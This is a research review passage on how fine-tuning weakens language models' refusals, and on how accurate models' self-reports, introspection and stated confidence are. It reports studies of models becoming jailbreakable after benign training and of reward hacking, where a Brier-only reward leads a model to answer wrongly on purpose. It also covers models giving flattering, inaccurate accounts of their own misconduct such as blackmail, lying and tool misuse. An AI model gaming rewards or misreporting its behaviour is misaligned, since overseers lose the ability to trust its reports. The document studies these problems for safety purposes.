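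Updating all the weights harmed general knowledge as well as safety. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples, while its attack success rate rose by 56 points. Refusals are therefore much more fragile than general knowledge, at least under this kind of training, but we can't assume that self-reports are as fragile as refusals.

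### How one task disturbs another

Researchers call this kind of disturbance "interference". A small training step on the new task raises the old task's loss if the gradients of the two losses point in partly opposite directions.

A toy example shows how this could weaken refusals. Suppose a model's probability of complying with a request is the logistic function of a score. The score is u for a harmless request and u − v for a harmful one, where u is the model's general tendency to comply and v is how strongly signs of harm count against complying. With u = 1 and v = 3, the model complies with 73% of harmless requests and 12% of harmful ones.

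Suppose we fine-tune the model on harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss on these examples depends only on u and falls as u rises. When u reaches 4, the model complies with 98% of harmless requests and 73% of harmful ones. But v is still 3, so the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it did before.

Real models seem to lose refusals in a similar way. *DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but a measure of the tendency to comply rose. Guo and colleagues decoded Llama's activations at each layer into words. After fine-tuning, the signal for words that begin a refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger.

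Guo and colleagues also tested the role of the late layers by replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the one from before fine-tuning. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model computes its next word from that activation, so replacing it replaces almost everything that determines the output. There is better evidence that the damage is shallow: after the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and ten seems too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful.

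### Do a few conflicting examples cause the damage?

One explanation is that a few unusual examples in the new data weaken safety behaviour because their gradients conflict strongly with it, while most harmless examples don't affect refusals. If so, a developer could protect a model by filtering out the unusual examples.

Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety, then fine-tuning Llama on the 100 that conflicted least. They used three versions of the model with different amounts of extra safety training. With one ranking method, attack success rates after fine-tuning were between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for 100 random examples. With a second method, they were between 61.8% and 70.6%, and for one version the rate was higher with the selected examples than with random ones.

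Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but a dataset can cause damage without strongly conflicting outliers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the general drift of fine-tuning is enough. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the least conflicting examples may still conflict somewhat. In the toy model, every example of compliance raises u, which conflicts with refusing, so choosing the mildest examples would slow the damage but not prevent it.

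The content of the training appears to matter, though "drift" can also suggest that it hardly does. Alssum and colleagues trained the same model with the same method on the same number of examples, and the attack success rate was 66.0% after training on mathematics and 6.2% after training on film reviews. The comparison isn't perfect, because a worked solution is much longer than a one-word review label and gives the model more text to learn from.

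### Why random drift would do less harm

The measured losses of safety behaviour are also far too large to come from random drift, as Springer and colleagues point out. If refusals depend on ten directions in a model with a billion weights, only about a hundred-millionth of a random change's squared length lies in those directions. They propose that the curvature of the new task's loss steers the weights toward them.

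A small example shows how. Take a model with two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Let the new task's loss be −a − cab, where c is a positive constant, and let the loss of safety be ½λb², where λ measures how sensitive safety is to b. At the start, the new task's gradient in b is zero, so training changes only a. But as a grows, the gradient in b becomes −ca, and b starts to grow too. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. The loss of safety is then

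½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as great. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It holds early in training if the curvature of the new task's loss links the two sets of directions, as c does here. This growth could explain why refusals sometimes seem stable for a few steps and then collapse.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support only part of this theory. They fine-tuned two small models on several datasets, had a judge score the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5, and calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in the sensitive directions. When all the weights could change, this measure separated most of the damaging datasets from the safer ones. It failed for one damaging subset of Alpaca and for models trained with a LoRA. It also captures only where the weights ended up. They did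 not measure the curvature that is supposed to move the weights there, because that would take too much computation.

The harmfulness scores also contradict the claim that some damage is inevitable. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With a LoRA, Llama scored 1.10 after training on either the mathematics problems or a dataset of dialogue summaries, so its safety did not measurably decline.

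In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) look for interference in the model's activations instead of its weights. They identify a small set of activation directions associated with refusing, and calculate what share of a training update's effect falls within them. As Llama-3.1-8B stopped refusing harmful requests, this share rose and the directions themselves shifted. Asif and Amiri conclude that ordinary catastrophic forgetting doesn't adequately explain the loss. But they trained the model on ten harmful examples, which directly reward compliance with harmful requests, so the experiment is weak evidence about accidental damage. Their proposed remedy is more relevant. It penalises changes along the refusal directions while the model learns an ordinary task, and it kept attack success rates close to those of the original models. This suggests that much of the damage comes from changes along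 a few directions.

### Conflict that develops during training

Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with the geometric account. Their results show that ordinary examples can degrade safety behaviour even without strongly conflicting outliers, and the geometric account gives good reason to think that these examples don't do so by pushing the weights in random directions. If the new task's gradient starts to conflict with safety only as the weights move, an example that looked harmless at the start may become damaging later, and choosing examples in advance would help only a little.

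Some of Alssum and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tried A-GEM, which stores a few safety examples and compares their gradient with the new task's throughout training. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the update. With 250 stored examples, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was 0.9% instead of 66.0%, while accuracy on mathematics was 22.6% instead of 24.8%.

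By contrast, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight is for safety only once, before the new training, and then penalises changes to the important ones. It left the attack success rate at 44.8%. We would expect this if the sensitive directions changed during training, but EWC also treats each weight separately, which could explain the result too. It also did much better on the other two tasks. The A-GEM result is stronger evidence, and suggests that conflict between gradients causes most of the damage, even though filtering the data beforehand can't remove it.

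This makes the weakening of refusals a questionable precedent for incidental forgetting. Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them also pushes the model towards compliance. In the toy model, the same change in u improves the new task and weakens refusals. This is spillover, a form of objective pressure, even though nobody intended it and the training data never mentioned refusals. The experiments don't show how much of the weakening comes from this push towards compliance and how much comes from unrelated changes. A control that trained the model on equally unfamiliar text without requests or answers would help separate the two.

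### What predicts how much a model forgets?

Of the measures that Shenfeld and colleagues tried, KL divergence on the new task best predicted forgetting. Most of their evidence comes from a small image classifier that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They then trained it only to classify digits as even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so many different sets of outputs could get a perfect score.

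This let them test whether KL divergence explains the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT, on arbitrarily chosen correct labels, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But when they calculated which correct labels would change the classifier's outputs least and trained on those, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the outputs it leads to, and SFT can have the same advantage with suitable examples.

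Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it trains on the model's own attempts. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a correct answer A with probability 0.3 and another correct answer B with probability 0.2. If we discard the wrong answer and keep the ratio of A to B, A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this is the closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.69. SFT on examples that always give B would result in a divergence of 1.61. In practice, reinforcement learning tends to favour the correct answer that is already more common, but even if it settled entirely on A, the divergence would be only 1.20.

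Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also trains on wrong answers, making them less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions in four ways. Training on the model's own correct answers, without penalising its wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers from another model to SFT did not reduce forgetting. The reduction therefore comes from using the model's own outputs.

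*Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion with larger models. It measures how much accuracy a model gains on the new task and loses, on average, on other tasks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, show a large difference.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
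| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Removing the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point made little difference in most cases. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

Two of the five other tasks were safety tests, so these results are relevant to refusals. If reinforcement learning had lowered both safety scores by 60 points, the average loss would have been 24 points unless other scores had risen to compensate. The average losses were near zero, so a drop that large is very unlikely. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals, so their KL result may not apply to safety.

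The looser relation in *Retaining by Doing*, a correlation of 0.52, means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. We can't compare this directly with the 71% from Shenfeld and colleagues, who fitted a curve, but some individual results are hard to reconcile with a simple law. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, its KL divergence was 39.3 and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, its KL divergence was 1,254.7, about 32 times as high, but it lost only 24.2 points. KL divergence can add up over a long response, so comparing tasks with different response lengths may be misleading. KL divergence is probably a better guide to forgetting within one task than across several.

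### Reinforcement learning still forgets

Most of this evidence comes from training on one new task, but continual learning involves many, and small losses can add up. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the model, because a model may easily retain a skill it had largely learned in pretraining.

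They compared the model's accuracy on each task right after training on that task with its accuracy at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. With GSPO, a later reinforcement learning algorithm, it fell from 70.1% to 55.9%, and with SFT it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT, but after GRPO the model's final score on navigation was 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training.

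Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. What matters for an old task is how far the model's outputs have moved on that task's own prompts. They prove that the fall in average reward on the old task can be no greater than

B√(HK/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1, responses have up to 200 tokens and K is 0.0001, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. This is only an upper limit, so a larger K allows more forgetting but doesn't guarantee it.

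In the toy model of refusals, the measured KL divergence depends on the choice of prompts. When u rises from 1 to 4, the divergence is about 0.51 on harmless requests and 0.83 on harmful ones, so measuring it only on the training prompts would understate the change in refusals. If training had instead changed a weight that affected only harmless requests, the divergence on harmful ones would have been zero.

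Penalising KL divergence on the current task raised GRPO's final accuracy on the 4-billion-parameter model from 48.5% to 52.2%, but did not consistently help across three model sizes. Luo and colleagues had more success by finding the weights that had changed most during each task and discouraging later changes to them. Adding this method to GSPO raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%, while protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights raised it only to 56.2%. Forgetting therefore depends on which weights change as well as how much they change. For self-reports, the equivalent of the old task is answering questions about the model itself, and a KL divergence measured on coding problems could stay small even if those answers changed a lot.

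## How much self-knowledge do current models have to lose?

Before we can say that training has damaged a model's self-reports, we need to know how accurate they were beforehand and how much of that accuracy came from knowledge of that particular model. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will give in to a mistaken user more often on law questions than on arithmetic. If most chatbots do the same, it could have predicted this from a general idea of how chatbots behave. To rule that out, we need to compare its predictions with a baseline made without using the model, such as predictions based only on how other models behaved.

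### What models say about their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar used this baseline in the largest test so far. Its nine behavioural evaluations covered demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (choosing an answer for its points rather than its truth), lying under pressure, blackmail and similar misconduct, and two behaviours of an airline booking agent (breaking the airline's policy and handing customers over to a human). The twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off.

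Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers measured the rate in every condition, asked the model to predict it, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they did not track them.

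| Who or what makes the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model that sees those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
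| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the items (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

The model clearly does better when it sees the test items, but not when it is asked about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the two questions work equally well. The 0.35 for other models' answers is slightly inflated, because averaging several answers removes noise that a single answer keeps. In a fairer comparison, a single model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

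A low correlation would mean little if there were nothing model-specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. For factual knowledge the share was only about 4%, since models find the same subjects hard. For the airline agent's policy violations it was about 97%, yet direct self-reports of those violations correlated with behaviour at just 0.01. (Each model had only seven test conditions there, so single results from that evaluation are very noisy.)

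The models may have a little self-knowledge. After controlling for other models' behaviour, answers based on the exact items still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. But a model could also produce this correlation by reading the items well in ways that the other models' average misses. Early data showed a larger advantage for self-prediction on two evaluations, but it disappeared on the final test data, which the researchers scored only once.

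### Denial and flattery

The 0.04 partly depends on whether models report that they might misbehave. A model that answers "0%" in every condition doesn't rank the conditions, and the researchers scored such answers as zero. Every model did this on the tool misuse evaluation. So a model could score low even if it has information about which situations make it more likely to misbehave.

To check for hidden self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reads a list of behaviours and says only how many it would engage in. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives its rate without a direct admission. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, the correlation was 0.00. Slang phrasing recovered a signal of about 0.47 on tool misuse, but only for one model. These tests make hidden self-knowledge less likely but don't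 rule it out.

Asking a model about itself consistently makes the answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves slightly higher than agents in general. The wording of the answers suggests this happens because a model asked "would you" tends to state a policy ("I would not"), but estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. When the prompt explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction about itself fell from 75% to zero.

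This matters for both reward pressure and forgetting because later training could change how readily a model admits to bad behaviour without changing what it knows. A test that recorded only the rate the model states would then show better or worse introspective accuracy, even though the model's knowledge hadn't changed.

Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves. On four evaluations that suited all the models, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a real improvement, so the result is weak evidence about whether scale helps. The frontier models did seem better than the smaller ones at predicting AI assistants in general.

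### Training a model on its own record

If ordinary models lack this knowledge, perhaps developers could teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own bias towards saying yes, which is how much more often a model endorses something when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". Each model saw sample questions and learned to state how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories of question left out of training.

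Fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so the table compares each trained model's predictions with both its new behaviour and its old.

| Model | Average change in the bias | Before training, with its behaviour then | After training, with its old behaviour | After training, with its new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
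| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour. Qwen's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour than with its new behaviour, so it was partly describing the model it used to be. For Gemma and DeepSeek, whose behaviour changed least, the two correlations were almost the same. The study's text says Llama also described its former self, but the published figures show the opposite. Either the table swaps Llama's two figures or Llama did not show the effect, so Qwen is the only clear case.

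The new knowledge was also narrow, as none of the training sets produced a broad gain across the other evaluations. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. A model can therefore become much better at predicting its response to one prompt while learning almost nothing about how it tends to behave across many.

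Even the single-prompt skill may come from learned facts. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained on its own behaviour predicted that behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge claims about how they would behave, and finds that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. These models are much smaller than the Llama 70B in the earlier experiment, and the task differs, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

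### Noticing an injected thought

The best evidence that models have access to something internal comes from tests in which Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations without changing the prompt. A correct report of the added concept therefore can't come from reading the prompt.

Such a control is easy to overlook. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines an experiment in which Llama models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. This looked like introspection, but a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the input words did as well or better. The labels could therefore be predicted from the text without introspection.

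Claude Opus 4.1's detection rate of about 20% has to be compared with its false-alarm rate. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice anything, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result. To check whether an injection simply makes the model say yes, Lindsey also injected concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Opus also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not work out the answer from its own text.

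The ability is fragile even in the best case. In one trial with the concept "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether anything unusual was happening, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 responses suggested the model had noticed the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent responses. Neither raised a false alarm, in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. But neither model correctly named more than 14% of the concepts at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name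 a word", so "apple" looks like a default guess when the model detects an injection but can't identify the concept.

Their controls also lower the estimate of how much is real detection. At one setting that worked well, the injected Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had. Only at some layers did it report its own injections more often than it made these false claims, and that excess is the better evidence of real detection.

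Injection tests on models that also accept images give similarly mixed results. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it in the picture, in 34.7% of trials, with false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts, 9% of random injections and nothing when there was no injection, but it named the concept only 3.3% of the time. That rose to 8.7% when the prompt just asked for the first word that came to mind. An injected model may therefore say the right word because the injection makes that word more likely, without any self-knowledge.

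*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains how a model might detect an injected concept without naming it. The paper traces detection in Gemma3-27B to two sets of features, which are parts of the network's computation that respond to particular patterns. One set favours the answer "No" by default. An injection activates the other set, in earlier layers, which suppresses the first and lets the model answer "Yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

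The model may detect only that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nothing is injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injected thought. Given a choice between a change to the text, a change to their activations and no change, they failed to tell the two kinds of change apart. This is a good reason to doubt that they monitor their activations as such. Still, a model that detects oddness caused by an injection has some information about its current state, and later training could damage the circuit that carries it.

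### Does a self-description carry a model's preferences?

In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves capture their preferences. If a description does, another model that follows it should make the same choices. They had ten models describe themselves, put each description in other models' prompts, and compared the models' choices on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should give a memorable rounded figure or the exact one.

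The fidelity score is 1 when two models choose each option equally often on every question, and 0 when they always choose opposite options. Scores tend to look high. A model that always picks the same option and one that picks at random still score 0.69 on that question. A model scored 0.979 against a second run of itself, and pairs of different models averaged 0.892.

Reading a model's 500-word self-description did not help other models match its choices. Their fidelity went from 0.892 to 0.875. Descriptions of 100 or 2,000 words did no better, nor did telling the model what its description was for. Reading its own description even moved a model away from its usual choices, lowering its score from 0.979 to 0.918, while a passage about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954.

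The prompt was not the obstacle, since other models reached a fidelity of between 0.955 and 0.960 when Babu and colleagues listed the author model's answers to the 110 questions. Written descriptions can work too. The researchers gave some models a 150-word policy stating a set of preferences and asked them to describe themselves while following it. Those descriptions raised other models' fidelity by 0.185, almost as much as the 0.198 from the policy text. But the models writing them could paraphrase the policy, and a model has no such text for its ordinary preferences.

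This shows that the ordinary descriptions leave out most of what distinguishes one model's choices from another's, as we would expect if they mainly describe a typical assistant. A description such as "I value honesty and care about people" may still be true of a model, but we can't infer from it whether the model prefers the rounded figure.

### Why these results are compatible

The tests measure different kinds of self-knowledge. An injected concept is present in the activations while the model answers, so a circuit can respond to it directly. How often a model gives in to users exists only as a pattern across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents such a rate. If so, training can teach a model to report information already in its activations, but it can only teach the model a rate as a fact to recall. They have not looked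 inside the models to test this hypothesis, but it would explain why training on single prompts worked so well and did not carry over to general tendencies.

As Lederman and Mahowald recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to make risky choices can describe that tendency when asked, and Bozoukov and colleagues then studied the mechanism. This finding is harder to explain, because a preference for risk is also a tendency across situations. But those models only had to name the direction in which training had pushed them. The correlations in the nine evaluations depend on more detailed knowledge, such as the subjects in which a model gives in most often. A model could know that it is sycophantic without knowing which subjects those are. Training may also create a general representation of "risk" that the model can put into words, whereas no simple concept corresponds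 to giving in more on law than on chemistry.

Confidence in a particular answer is different because the model can use what it has just computed about the question. The comparison by Kadavath and colleagues suggests at least some of this knowledge is specific to the model.

### What training could destroy

If a model's self-report is a generic description of AI assistants, it depends on little model-specific knowledge that further training could erase. The report will become less accurate mainly when the model stops behaving like a typical assistant.

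A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. Let a model's behaviour in each condition be s + m, where s is the pattern that all assistants share and m is this model's own deviation, unrelated to s. A report that describes the shared pattern perfectly then has a correlation with behaviour of

√(Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(m))).

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If later training doubles the size of the model's deviations, Var(m) quadruples and the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the report is unchanged and the model has forgotten nothing. For instance, continual training might make a coding agent unusually willing to delete files. If it still said that it rarely deletes anything without asking, that would be a fair description of other coding agents but not of itself.

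In the fine-tuning experiments, Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.408 after it trained on its own record. But predictions based on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.119, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting the second gain from the first, a rough correction, leaves 0.289 that might be self-knowledge. Llama's self-reports on demographic bias also improved when it learned to predict its responses to single prompts, but nearly all of that gain came from more typical behaviour. Without the baseline of predictions from other models, both results would have looked like pure gains in introspection, and a model that became less typical would seem to have lost some.

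Forgetting could still erode the generic knowledge. The model should then also get worse at predicting how other assistants behave, while predictions of the model's behaviour based on other models' behaviour should stay as accurate as before. If the model drifted away from typical behaviour, the predictions based on other models would get worse too.

A self-report that correlates with behaviour at 0.04 can hardly become less informative, although training could make it misleading. Models' ability to detect injected thoughts has more room to decline, but researchers would need about 200 injections before training and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 20% to 10%. They could better test for forgetting by measuring models' confidence in individual answers, which starts out much more accurate and can be checked on any question with a known answer.

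## What does training do to a self-report that no reward touches?

In ordinary RLVR, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. If the model then states its confidence, it gets the same reward whether it says 60% or 100%. As long as the confidence comes after the answer, the reward does not, on average, push it up or down. The confidence can still change, because the model produces it with the same weights that training adjusts to improve the answers.

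### Confidence stated after the answer

Suppose a model reads a question x, writes an answer y, and then adds a report c, either "sure" or "unsure". Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Training therefore makes the report the model wrote more probable if the answer was right and less probable if it was wrong. We might expect this to favour "sure", since a model may well write "sure" more often when it is right.

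In fact the effects cancel. The part of the gradient that acts through the report's own probability is

E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(c|x,y)],

where R(y) is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(c|x,y) is the probability of the report given the question and the answer. If we hold the answer fixed, R(y) − b is a constant. The average of the rest over all possible reports is

Σ π(c|x,y) ∇log π(c|x,y) = Σ ∇π(c|x,y) = ∇1 = 0.

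The first step holds because π∇log π equals ∇π, and the second because the probabilities of all the reports add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Both steps hold for every answer, so the whole expression is zero.

For example, suppose the model writes "sure" with probability 0.7, and a single number, the logit, controls this probability. After a right answer, each "sure" raises the logit in proportion to 0.3, and each "unsure" lowers it in proportion to 0.7. The average change is

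0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The model writes "sure" more often, but each "unsure" has a larger effect, so the changes average to zero. After a wrong answer the signs flip and the average is still zero. This holds even if the model writes "sure" 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, because the changes cancel separately for right and wrong answers.

If people ask for the self-report only after training ends, its words never appear in training, so the gradient has no term for them.

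### Confidence expressed before the answer

A model can also show confidence or doubt before it answers, for instance in its reasoning. The answer then depends partly on that stance, so the reward does too. Suppose the model starts confidently with probability 0.7 and hedges with probability 0.3. It gets the answer right 60% of the time after a confident start and 20% of the time after hedging, perhaps because hedging often leads to a vague answer that the checker marks wrong. The average push on the logit for a confident start is

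0.7 × 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.084.

This is positive, so each update tends to make the model start confidently more often. If both kinds of start led to the same success rate, the push would be zero. If expressing doubt led the model to check its work and succeed more often, the push would be negative, and training would tend to make the model express doubt more often.

A reward for correctness can therefore directly affect the doubts a model expresses while reasoning, but not a number it adds at the end.

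### How the report can still change

Training can still change the report because the report shares weights with the reasoning and the answer. The cancellation above removes only the part of the reward's gradient that comes from the report's own words. The part from the reasoning and the answer remains, and each training step along it changes the average stated confidence unless that step is at right angles to the gradient of that confidence.

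Suppose one weight, w, raises both the logit for starting confidently and the logit for writing "sure" at the end. The push of 0.084 on the confident start also raises w. With a step size of 1, the logit for "sure" rises from 0.847 to 0.931, and the probability of "sure" rises from 70% to 71.7%. Training has made the report more confident even though the reward doesn't depend on the report. Confidence rises only because w raises both logits in this example. In a real model, weight changes that improve answers might make reports more confident, less confident, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

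Training can also change a self-report by changing the text before it. A model that states its confidence after an answer can read its own reasoning. If training makes that reasoning more decisive, the stated confidence may rise even though the model would still report the same confidence after reading the same text. This can't happen if someone asks for the report in a separate conversation without the graded answer, where training can affect the report only through the shared weights.

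Sampling noise is a weaker influence. The direct push on the report averages zero, but each update uses a limited number of responses, so the push in any one update is usually slightly off zero. With 512 responses, half of them right, and a 70% chance of "sure", the typical random push on the logit is about 0.01. Over 500 updates, these pushes partly cancel and add up to about 0.23. A steady push a hundredth as strong as the 0.084 above would add up to 0.42. Noise can move the confidence in one run, but it shouldn't make several runs drift in the same direction.

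### Nothing pulls the report back

If the report does drift, a reward for correctness does nothing to correct it. We can see this by comparing it with a reward that does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The reward is

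R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)².

A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.6² = 0.36 if it states 60% confidence. If it states 95%, the average falls to 0.36 − 0.35² ≈ 0.24. The reward therefore pushes the stated confidence back towards 60%, whatever caused the error. It also favours the answer most likely to be right, because the squared term grows with the chance of being right. Under a reward for correctness alone, the average is 0.60 whatever confidence the model states.

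The calibration penalty, the Brier score, needs a reward for correctness beside it. Without one, a model that accurately states its probability of being correct, p, earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. It can earn that maximum by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was trained on questions that combine facts from several passages. The model's accuracy was 65.7% with the correctness reward alone, zero with the Brier score alone, and 65.0% with both.

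Some developers penalise KL divergence from the original model, which would pull a self-report back towards its original form. The penalty keeps the report accurate only if it was accurate at the start and the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The penalty also has little effect on reports that never appear in the training text. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues used one.

### A model asked about its confidence only after training

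Damani and colleagues also trained a model on correctness alone, which closely resembles continual training that never rewards self-reports. They started from the base Qwen2.5-7B model and used 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The model gave no confidence figure during training. At evaluation, after it finished each answer, they added a line asking for its confidence as a number between 0 and 100.

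They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and with Qwen3-8B. The table gives each figure before and after training on correctness.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
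| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B, unfamiliar tasks | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
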